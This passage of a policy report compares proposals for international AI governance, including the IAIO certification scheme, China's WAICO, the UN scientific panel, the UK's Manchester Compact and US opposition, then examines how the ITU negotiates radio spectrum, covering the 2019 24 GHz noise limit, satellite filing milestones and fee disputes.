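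Certification would matter because participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. If a carmaker in a certified country used driving software from an uncertified one, other participants would have to refuse to import the car. Trager and colleagues would even apply the rule to AI that helped develop a product, which could include a medicine. It is hard to see how a customs officer would detect that, since a pill carries no trace of the model that helped design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and mention techniques for tracing digital files, but these would help little if a company did not disclose which model its chemists had used.

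Participants could also refuse to export specialized chips, advanced models and other inputs to uncertified countries. Chips are easier to control than software because only one user can possess a given chip at a time. Governments already coordinate similar controls on missile technology and on chemicals that could be used to make weapons. Under a "no undercut" policy, a buyer that one member refuses cannot simply turn to another.

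An optional rule would require a country to write the import and export restrictions into its law to keep its own certificate. This would make enforcement harder to avoid. Governments are usually tempted to let others bear the burden of punishing a rule-breaker, but here the restrictions would apply unless a government acted to change them, much as an ICAO standard applies to a state that does nothing. Trager and colleagues expect this version to need more political will at the start.

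### What the design borrows

Trager and colleagues borrow ICAO's division of labour between an international body and national regulators. ICAO sets minimum standards and audits states, while regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decide whether to let a country's airlines in. An IAIO certificate would be more decisive than an ICAO audit, because participants would have committed in advance to act on it.

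The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, works in a similar way. It audits its member states but cannot punish them, though foreign ports may detain or refuse entry to ships from a state that falls short. The IMO is also the precedent for requiring members to put enforcement into national law, and both it and ICAO help states that struggle to comply.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded to fight money laundering, is the model for judging results. Its assessors read a country's laws and also check 11 outcomes to see whether the authorities apply those laws effectively. The FATF then puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Checking how laws are applied suits AI well, because a government could copy the IAIO's rules into law and then never inspect a developer.

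Trager and colleagues offer two figures as evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew many thousandfold, and 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The first figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to ICAO rather than to better engines, navigation and national regulators. The second measures compliance rather than money laundering, and they admit that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. They also cite better evidence for an import ban, from a broader study which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

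### Rivals, secrets and trade law

Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the IAIO should be a UN agency like ICAO, because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in safe aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, but have diverging interests in AI regulation. They suggest two alternatives: an independent non-profit organization, like the one that manages the internet's domain names, or a partnership between governments and private organizations. Either could avoid some diplomatic deadlock, but would have to work harder to persuade governments that it had a right to judge them.

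The threat of losing market access would also put less pressure on the countries that matter most. In the earlier example with two countries, a country gained 1 by skipping testing but lost 2 when it was shut out of the other's market. If that market were worth only 0.5, the country would still gain 0.5 overall by skipping testing. A small country whose companies sell mostly abroad would have a strong reason to seek certification. The United States and China have large home markets and their own leading developers, so each would lose less by staying out. If either did, the certified market would be smaller and other countries would have less reason to join.

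A related danger is that an important country joins and then leaves. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, other members could follow by dropping the duty to enforce, or the whole agreement could collapse.

Inspections could also leak secrets, because an inspector who learns enough to judge a model may learn how to build one. Some countries might join partly to gain this knowledge, as some are believed to have done with the IAEA. The design reduces the risk by leaving inspections to each country's own regulator, but the IAIO would still need technical knowledge to write good standards. For example, if a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the IAIO would need to know this to lower its licensing threshold, but the company and its government would want to keep it from their rivals.

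The IAEA faced a similar difficulty after the Gulf War, when it began to use intelligence from member states. It had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, limited who could see the material and let states brief its director general privately. Trager and colleagues think similar measures would help the IAIO but not solve the problem. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining its reasons, though other states might find the recommendation less convincing. The trade-off seems hard to escape, because the less the IAIO sees of a country's developers, the more other countries have to trust that country's regulator, and rivals lack that trust.

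International trade law looks like a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization agreements let countries restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, provided the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A separate exception covers essential security interests. Trager and colleagues conclude that the IAIO's restrictions appear compatible with these rules. They are less certain that the exceptions cover how a product was made as well as the product itself. This matters because a car designed with unlicensed AI might be no more dangerous than any other car.

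### The UN's decision against an agency

The UN's advisory body on AI considered recommending an international agency but decided against it in its final report in September 2024. It left open the option of creating a stronger institution later, with powers to monitor and enforce rules, if the risks became more serious. For now, it proposed lighter arrangements, including an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments.

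In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed terms for the dialogue, named the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and for the panel, named the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarize existing research in an annual report. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, so the panel closely resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described. The dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sees little substance in these efforts, since neither can produce binding rules and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. That is a fair description of their powers, but the advisory body had chosen to build agreement first, and the design that Trager and colleagues propose also depends on consensus about minimum standards.

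### OpenAI and international standards

Some of the companies that a global body would regulate have also called for international rules. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. Trager and colleagues prefer their own model. An IAEA for AI would inspect AI activities centrally and refer violations to the Security Council, a process they consider highly politicized and too slow for AI.

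OpenAI's position in September 2026 was less specific about institutions but more ambitious about the rules. Lehane (2026), who heads OpenAI's global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would advocate compatible international approaches to measuring what AI can do, managing its risks, keeping it under human control and deciding when developers should slow down or stop. Lehane wants the United States to establish credible standards at home so that it can lead internationally.

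A rule on when developers must stop would be harder to agree than anything in the licensing scheme. A licensed developer can still sell its model once it has met the conditions, whereas a developer that stops gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI would therefore benefit from a rule that stopped its competitors at the same point. The proposal may still be sincere, but governments would need an independent way to set that point. Compatible national standards would provide one only if somebody compared how regulators applied them.

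### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China founded a global AI organization while others were debating designs for one. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported that WAICO will be based in Shanghai and operate outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the next day he told a conference in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table.

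Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the full list by region in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
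|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

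The United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and all European Union members are absent from WAICO. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, but Magliveras expects it to appeal mainly to countries in Asia and Africa, and possibly Latin America.

The agreement covers only civilian AI. The functions Magliveras lists for WAICO include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development and coordinating national rules and technical standards. None of them involves licensing models, inspecting developers or certifying countries. One of WAICO's stated purposes is to address AI risks, and Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. But according to SESEC, its work priorities start with building skills and widening access to AI. In Ho and colleagues' terms, WAICO is closer to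 a Frontier AI Collaborative than to a governance organization.

WAICO has a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present at a Council meeting. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, a valid meeting would need at least 20 states, and 14 votes would carry a decision at a meeting of that size if nobody abstained. China would have no veto under these rules, although it may have great influence as the host and as a supplier of technology. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. With the Council's approval, WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the money does not distort its aims.

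The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it, but it is unclear whether three have. WAICO was still settling its leadership in August 2026, according to SESEC. Magliveras worries about what would happen if only a few states ratified at first. With three members, two could hold a valid meeting and make decisions for the organization, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone.

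WAICO is evidence that governments can agree on a new AI organization quickly, since only a year passed between Li's proposal and the signing. But they agreed without giving it any power to inspect or penalize them, and without most of the countries that might have objected to China's leading role. An organization like the IAIO would need both that power and those countries.

RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that 25 states had signed Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and supply-chain security, by October 2026, and that only Kazakhstan also belonged to WAICO. American officials have drafted a letter to 35 partner countries warning that Pax Silica may be incompatible with rival frameworks, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in the Astana Times. They had not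 sent it by early November.

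## The case for small groups, networks and national rules

Pax Silica and WAICO overlap, and neither has authority over the other. Scholars call this a regime complex, in which overlapping institutions govern one subject and no single body is in charge. Some analysts expect AI governance to stay this way and think it could work better than one agency. Others want a few capable governments to agree first and let the rest join later. President Donald Trump's administration rejects international regulation of AI and would leave the rules to each country.

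### Overlapping institutions

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons why a regime complex suits AI. First, assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits with poorer countries and preventing attacks require different skills, so different institutions can do them at the same time. Second, membership can vary with the task. Nearly every state might discuss access to AI, while a few with the right laboratories work on testing. Third, governments can start with non-binding declarations instead of spending years on a treaty that may never enter into force.

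Climate policy is already split among the UN's framework convention, the IPCC, the World Bank, several funds and a coalition of large cities, none of which can give orders to the others. But the Carnegie Endowment treats cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers led to extreme fragmentation there. The United States, the European Union and China each took a different approach to the internet. Similar differences over AI were visible by 2024, so cyberspace may be a closer comparison than climate policy.

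*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how many forums now deal with AI. Between mid-June and late July 2026, G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives in France, the UN and the ITU held separate meetings in Geneva, China hosted a conference in Shanghai, and the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. At a discussion held that July by Brookings, a Washington think tank, experts saw the different forums converging on a common set of risks, partly because two international scientific reports had covered the same ones. This coordination happened without anyone in charge, and it had lapses. In May the G7 updated its reporting framework for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process, but its leaders' declarations in June did not mention it. One of the experts thought the UN's most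 plausible role was to coordinate the forums rather than write new frameworks.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) shows how hard it can be to add another institution. Canada and France proposed it in 2018 as an AI counterpart to the IPCC. The United States refused at first, then joined in 2020, partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), GPAI had three weaknesses:

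- Centres in Montreal and Paris ran all the working groups, so other members felt that the organization belonged to its two founders.
- It had no stable budget. Governments found it nearly impossible to give money to a centre that belonged to another government, and staff kept leaving.
- Its experts expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries wanted them to produce only practical tools.

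In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its own AI work. Brookings concludes that the UN should reuse an existing body rather than build one, and that any new body would need at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The total of $25 million to $35 million is very little for a group of rich countries, but nobody had agreed who would pay.

Brookings also concludes more broadly that regime complexes are "stronger, more agile, and less prone to capture" than single organizations. GPAI is odd evidence for this, because it was itself a small group with no power over anyone. Its troubles count against new small groups as much as against new agencies, and the remedy was to move more of the work into one organization. The OECD's AI principles are a better example. They grew out of G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017, the OECD adopted them in 2019, and the G20,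 a forum of large economies, then based its own principles on them. More than 50 countries have now agreed to the OECD principles. But a duty to hold back a profitable model would be much harder for governments to accept than a set of principles.

### What a central body would gain and lose

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare one central body with several separate ones. It treats centralization as a matter of degree and judges it by six criteria.

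| Criterion | What it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | A central body | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Cost of participation | A central body | Hundreds of environmental agreements, many of them overlapping, stretch the staff and budgets of poorer states |
| Slowness and brittleness | Separate bodies | The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
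| Breadth against depth | Separate bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping (choosing the forum that suits one's own side) | Depends on the design | Campaigners and some states left a stalled UN forum and achieved a treaty banning landmines elsewhere |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades |

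Separate bodies can work against each other if none has the power to settle a conflict. The Montreal Protocol, which the UN white paper praises as a targeted agreement, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct the mistake. Something similar could happen in AI if a privacy rule made developers delete records needed for accident investigations under a safety rule.

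Cihon and colleagues compare the speed of two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to cut them by 38% among 125 parties. The length of the talks grew faster than the number of parties, although the later round also covered more subjects. Cihon and colleagues also expect talks on AI to be slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and because companies know more about the technology than governments do.

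A brittle institution breaks, or falls under the control of those it should regulate, instead of adapting. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, but powerful states and companies can also afford to send people to every meeting of many separate bodies. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate bodies would all have to fail at once for the whole system to fail. If five bodies each had an independent 20% chance of failing, all five would fail about once in 3,000 cases. But a quarrel between the United States and China would strain all five at once, so their failures would not be independent. Each body that failed would also leave its own part of the work undone.

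The hardest trade-off is between strict rules and wide membership. A central body will probably have to either weaken its rules or do without some members. The IAIO has this difficulty with the United States and China.

Cihon and colleagues take neither side. They think a modular organization that covers a coherent set of issues and can adapt to new technology may be desirable, but that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps. They also warn that the real problem may be rivalry between states, which no institutional design can fix. The WTO and the World Bank had American support from the start, so their influence may simply reflect American power.

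By those three tests, results in 2026 are mixed. The scientific reports have helped forums agree on what the risks are. But Pax Silica and WAICO may yet conflict, and no international body checks whether a country regulates its frontier developers.

### A few capable states first

Cihon and colleagues mention that starting with a critical mass of the countries that matter most might avoid the trade-off between breadth and depth. In AI, very few countries may be needed. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's scientific panel as reporting that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An agreement between these two countries would cover about 90% of that computing power, roughly nine times as much as an agreement among all the others.

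The two governments do talk. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the visit led to a more pragmatic approach to AI. But distrust still limits cooperation, and the experts at the Brookings discussion thought the two countries might diverge on standards for AI agents.

The group that has done the most technical work on testing, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not include China. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*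 (2025) linked the change to a new emphasis on testing methods. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the network.

The network published its first full guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, how to score and record the results, and how hard to try to draw out a model's best performance. Differences in these choices can lead two institutes to report different results for the same model. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 20% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while an institute that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89%, if the attempts are independent.

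Such guidance suits a voluntary network because every member gains from comparable results. It neither obliges anyone to run a test nor sets a score above which a developer must hold a model back. Canada's institute argues that, when sharing results, evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.

Other countries may find it difficult to join later. NIST, the American standards agency, explains in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its AI centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is unlikely to join a group on those terms, and the existing members might not want it to.

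Britain is trying a forum that includes both rivals. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the outline of this "Manchester Compact", which has four parts:

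- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These four parts require very different things. Reporting an incident may embarrass a company, but letting outside experts in could expose its most valuable secrets. Keeping control of AI is partly an unsolved technical problem, since Burnham's own office warns of systems that nobody could be sure of controlling. Governments could sign up to all four parts and still disagree about what counts as control. Much therefore depends on the standards AISI is due to publish for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

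Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants an international agreement before a dedicated British AI law. OpenAI's Lehane favours the opposite order for the United States. Waiting avoids a national law that later clashes with the agreement, but it leaves Britain without a working example of its own to point to.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. If only willing countries signed, the compact would lose its main advantage over the testing network.

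### The American case against international rules

The American reservations are strong. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI by consensus, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Six months later, in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 UN member states did not vote.

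The American delegation called the panel and the related dialogue between governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US Mission, also said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected that the UN had not chosen the panel's members openly. UN Secretary-General António Guterres replied that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

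This panel cannot regulate anything, so the charge of overreach does not fit it well. It has two American members and two Chinese, and its chairs declined to recommend any policies in their first report because they feared politicizing it. The objection is stronger against a body with more power. If an AI agency adopted rules as ICAO does, other governments could pass a standard that the United States opposed. The United States could file a difference, but if the agency controlled access to markets, as the IAIO would, American companies might lose that access.

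Trump went further at the UN on 22 September 2026, rejecting "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He gave three reasons: AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution, whoever masters it first wins, and the people who warn about it are the same ones who warned about climate change. The last reason rests on his false claim that climate change is a hoax, and even if that claim were true, it would be weak evidence about AI. Trump added that the United States would watch AI through its Department of Justice (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). The same day, Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump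 calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

The claim that the first to master AI wins is the most serious of the three, because the threat of later punishment would not deter a country that believed it. But it is an argument only against rules that slow the United States more than its rivals. A rule that slowed China equally, with compliance that inspectors could verify, would not change the American lead.

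According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows American statements at the UN, the general US position is that no international body can impose centralized mandates or global regimes that constrain AI. That position is compatible with voluntary cooperation. The United States remains in the testing network, and it sent a White House adviser to the Geneva dialogue to speak about adoption and economic growth.

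The American approach is also mostly voluntary at home. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order of June 2026 allows developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing and does not directly mention testing, although the government's AI standards centre has separate agreements with five developers. The European Union has a binding law with fines, but in 2026 it postponed the law's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. California has a law on reporting AI risks and has worked with New York on a common definition of an AI incident.

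National law is enforced by courts and inspectors, which none of the international proposals can yet offer. A government can also change its own law without the agreement of 192 other countries. But AI models cross borders easily, which weakens national rules, and countries without leading developers depend on decisions made elsewhere. For example, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about their access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

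### The questions in dispute

Supporters of existing agencies, of a new organization and of smaller arrangements disagree mainly about how governments will behave. They disagree on six questions, and ICAO, the ITU and WIPO have faced versions of most of these.

1. Can rivals agree? The Manchester Compact depends on it. The testing network went ahead without China, and got technical guidance but no limits on anyone.
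2. Does a technical body survive political questions? Those who would use the ITU hope that engineers' habits of cooperation will carry over to AI safety. The US government expects authoritarian states to use such a body for their own ends.
3. Do strong states stay in the forum? If they leave whenever they expect to lose, a universal organization may end up regulating only the countries that build no frontier models.
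4. Does anyone comply? The IAIO's designers rely on the threat of lost trade, whereas supporters of technical bodies rely more on expertise and habit. A skeptic would ask how many countries follow the rules they have already accepted.
5. Do rules arrive in time? ICAO standards and treaties take years. National governments and small groups can move faster, but their rules may then conflict.
6. Is AI similar enough to aviation, radio and intellectual property? An unsafe aircraft has to land somewhere, and a badly tuned transmitter interferes with its neighbours. If a dangerous model gives no such sign until someone misuses it, a rule that worked for aircraft or transmitters could fail for AI even if governments behaved just as well.

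## How rivals agree on radio spectrum

Of the three bodies, the ITU has the strongest record of agreement between rivals. The United States and China compete to build satellite and mobile networks, but they negotiate the Radio Regulations at the same conferences, and China will host the next one in Shanghai in 2027.

Rival countries have a physical reason to cooperate on radio spectrum. A receiver has trouble separating two signals that reach it on the same frequency at similar strength. If two neighbouring countries each put a station on one frequency near their border, listeners there may hear neither properly. Aircraft, ships and satellites carry transmitters from country to country, which makes the problem worldwide. Grace Koh led the American delegation to the 2019 world radiocommunication conference. In *Written Testimony of Grace Koh* (2026), she explains that each country controls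 spectrum at home but none can get its full value without international rules. Shared bands also save money, because manufacturers can sell the same equipment in many countries.

A country that ignored the international frequency plan would usually disrupt its own radio services as well as its neighbours'. Deliberate jamming is an exception, because the jammer wants the interference. The hard part is dividing up the frequencies, because mobile operators, satellite companies, armed forces and scientists often want the same ones.

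### From the 2015 agenda to the 2019 treaty

Each world radiocommunication conference sets the agenda for the next. The 2019 conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, therefore worked from an agenda that governments had agreed in 2015. One item was to find more spectrum for 5G mobile networks, and a 2015 resolution named the bands to study.

It is hard to add an item once governments have fixed a conference's agenda. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Prioritize Satellite Spectrum Sharing at WRC, Groups Say* (2026) quotes Gerald Adams, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, who knows of no established precedent for adopting a reform without an agenda item. If a problem appears just after the agenda is fixed, a decision could take nearly eight years, with about four to get the problem onto the next agenda and four more for the studies.

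Those studies take up most of the time between conferences. Engineers from governments and companies work out how much one service would interfere with another, and under what conditions the two could share a band. But Koh says the studies only define what is feasible. Governments then decide how much interference to accept, weighing economic growth against security, safety and science.

Meanwhile, governments look for allies, and most do so through six regional groups, which cover the Americas, Europe, Africa, the Arab states, the Asia-Pacific region, and Russia with several of its neighbours. A group can represent dozens of countries, so outsiders try to influence its position early. In December 2018, for example, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, took its concerns about 5G to the Asia-Pacific group. A few months before the conference, a preparatory meeting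 compiles the technical and regulatory options, and these largely determine which outcomes are possible.

The conference lasts four weeks. In 2019 the United States sent 167 delegates and China sent 183, which Koh thinks may have been the first time the Chinese delegation was larger. Small groups draft text on each item, and anything they can't settle goes to committees and finally to the chair. Delegates treat a vote as a sign that diplomacy has failed. A country that blocks one item may need help on another, and if the talks collapse, it may have to wait four years for another chance.

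Political quarrels also come up. According to ITU minutes, a late plenary meeting in 2019 approved a revised resolution on assistance to Palestine, and the chair thanked the Arab group, Palestine, Israel, Egypt and the United States for their compromise. Koh says diplomats usually settle this issue quietly so that it doesn't derail the technical work.

The same meeting had 47 items on its agenda, including the sixty-second batch of treaty text from the committee that checks the wording in six languages. Near the end, delegates considered a leftover change to a footnote and then the deadline for further reservations. Country footnotes and reservations both let a country accept a treaty that doesn't quite suit it. A country footnote lets named countries use a band differently if other governments agree, while a country can make a reservation without their agreement. The United States typically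 signs with reservations or declarations that keep its commitments compatible with American law.

### The noise limit at 24 GHz

The hardest dispute in 2019 was over a band that weather satellites use. Water vapour gives off a faint natural signal at about 23.8 gigahertz (GHz), which satellites measure from 23.6 to 24 GHz to help forecasters. Governments wanted to open 24.25 to 27.5 GHz to 5G. A 5G transmitter leaks some power outside its own band, and a satellite sensor cannot separate this noise from the water vapour signal. The leaked power carries no information for phone users (Lubar and Kunkee, 2020). Experts disagreed about how much of it would spoil the measurements.

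Regulators express such limits in decibel watts (dBW), a scale on which 0 is one watt and every drop of 10 divides the power by ten. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a limit of −20 dBW in each 200 megahertz of spectrum. Nexus Decode's *Weather forecasters lost the battle for strict interference limits on 5G* (2019) reports that studies by two other US agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), found that the limit might have to be as low as −52.4 dBW, which is about 1,700 times less power.

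The conference adopted an initial limit of −33 dBW for base stations. WMO (2019) said this limit could allow nearly ten times more interference than the WMO had recommended, which implies that the WMO wanted a limit of about −43 dBW.

| Limit for a 5G base station | dBW per 200 MHz | Milliwatts per 200 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| FCC proposal | −20 | 10 |
| Adopted, for stations in use by 1 September 2027 | −33 | 0.5 |
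| Adopted, for stations brought into use later | −39 | 0.13 |
| WMO recommendation (implied) | about −43 | about 0.05 |
| Strictest figure from NASA and NOAA | −52.4 | 0.006 |

Phones and other mobile devices got looser limits of −29 and then −35.

Delegates called the two-stage compromise "grandfather backwards", according to PolicyTracker. The limit on 5G companies is looser at first, when there are few stations, and tightens as the number grows. But stations that start operating before the deadline can keep the looser limit permanently. If half the stations in an area predate the deadline and every station leaks as much as it is allowed to, total leakage falls only to about 63% of what the looser limit would allow. If nine in ten predate it, the total falls only to about 93%. The WMO warned that companies might install 5G faster than expected and so cause more interference.

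Petteri Taalas, then the WMO's Secretary-General, told the conference that the decision could significantly degrade data that all national weather services need. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also thought the limit too weak, according to SpaceNews. In a 2020 letter, the WMO said the ITU's own studies had recommended a stricter limit. An ITU spokesperson told the American Institute of Physics that governments had based the limits partly on studies and partly on what countries had proposed.

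Governments accepted a noise limit in this agreement to get a worldwide market for 5G equipment. According to PolicyTracker, delegates badly wanted the same 5G conditions everywhere and feared that each region would otherwise write its own rules. Mutual interference cannot explain the agreement, because the satellite sensors only receive signals and so do no harm to 5G, and a mobile operator gains nothing from leaking less noise.

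### Satellites that exist only on paper

The radio rules also govern who may use which orbits and frequencies. A government files plans with the ITU on an operator's behalf, and anyone who files later for the same frequencies and orbits has to coordinate with the earlier applicant. A government does not need to own a rocket to file. These rules reward governments for filing early and for more satellites than they expect to launch. People in the industry call the extra ones "paper satellites".

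In 2019 governments responded by setting deployment milestones for large constellations, which are fleets of satellites in low orbits. An operator must launch 10% of its satellites within nine years of filing, 50% within twelve and all of them within fourteen (Forrester, 2026, *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*). Operators can therefore no longer hold a place indefinitely without launching satellites.

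But nine years is still a long time to hold a place. TechNews' *申報 24.4 萬顆衛星、在軌僅千餘顆，中國遭批頻譜囤積* (2026) reports that China has filed for about 244,000 communications satellites in low orbits but has only 1,300 to 1,900 in orbit. If China launched them exactly on schedule, it would need 24,400 in orbit by the ninth year. In the last two years of the schedule, it would have to launch another 122,000, or about 167 a day. Baranda's *China pretende lanzar cerca de 200.000 satélites mientras EE.UU. denuncia comportamientos atípicos* (2026) reports that the United States has complained of atypical behaviour and that experts doubt China can carry out its plans.

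Companies outside China also plan to launch enormous numbers of satellites. In *1.7 Million Satellites*, the satellite analyst Canales (2026) counts about 1.7 million satellites in companies' applications and about 14,500 in orbit. A study by the European Southern Observatory urges the FCC to cap the total at 100,000 to protect astronomy.

It is too early to know how strictly the ITU will apply the milestones to the largest constellations. The ITU has refused at least one request for more time, from the American company Globalstar for a French-licensed fleet, according to SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026). If it often granted such requests, the milestones would do little to discourage speculative filings.

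### Who pays for the filings

ITU staff have to examine every filing, and filings have become more numerous and more complex. According to ITU's *Satellite Network Filings* (2026), fees have not covered the cost since 2021. The secretariat calculates the full cost at about 15.75 million Swiss francs. Members' general contributions make up the shortfall, so countries that file nothing help pay for examining other countries' filings.

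Part of the argument is about free filings. Every member gets one a year, and governments with many filings can use it for the most complex and expensive. Some developing countries share theirs with large multinational companies. The secretariat suggested two remedies:

- The free filing could go to each country's cheapest filing of the year, which would have raised an extra 989,166 francs in 2024.
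- Only the least developed countries, small island states, landlocked developing countries and economies in transition could get one. That would have raised about 772,000 francs.

Either change would cover only a small part of the total cost, so most of any increase would have to come from higher fees.

The United States opposed the secretariat's method in April 2026. It conceded that fees did not match costs perfectly, but it wanted a more comprehensive model and noted that members had not reached consensus. According to the ITU, a working group of its Council could not agree on what an earlier conference resolution on cost recovery required and recommended sending the question to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha.

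Members also disagreed over delays. The *Multicountry contribution* (2026) from Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Malaysia and Morocco called for a review of the fees and action on slow processing. The Council decided to strengthen the satellite filings department for two years to reduce the backlog. In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States asked the Doha conference to adopt a new resolution on transparent, predictable and efficient processing and to amend the resolution on cost recovery. Only authorized ITU users can see the conference's provisional decisions, according to CircleID, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether governments settled the matter.

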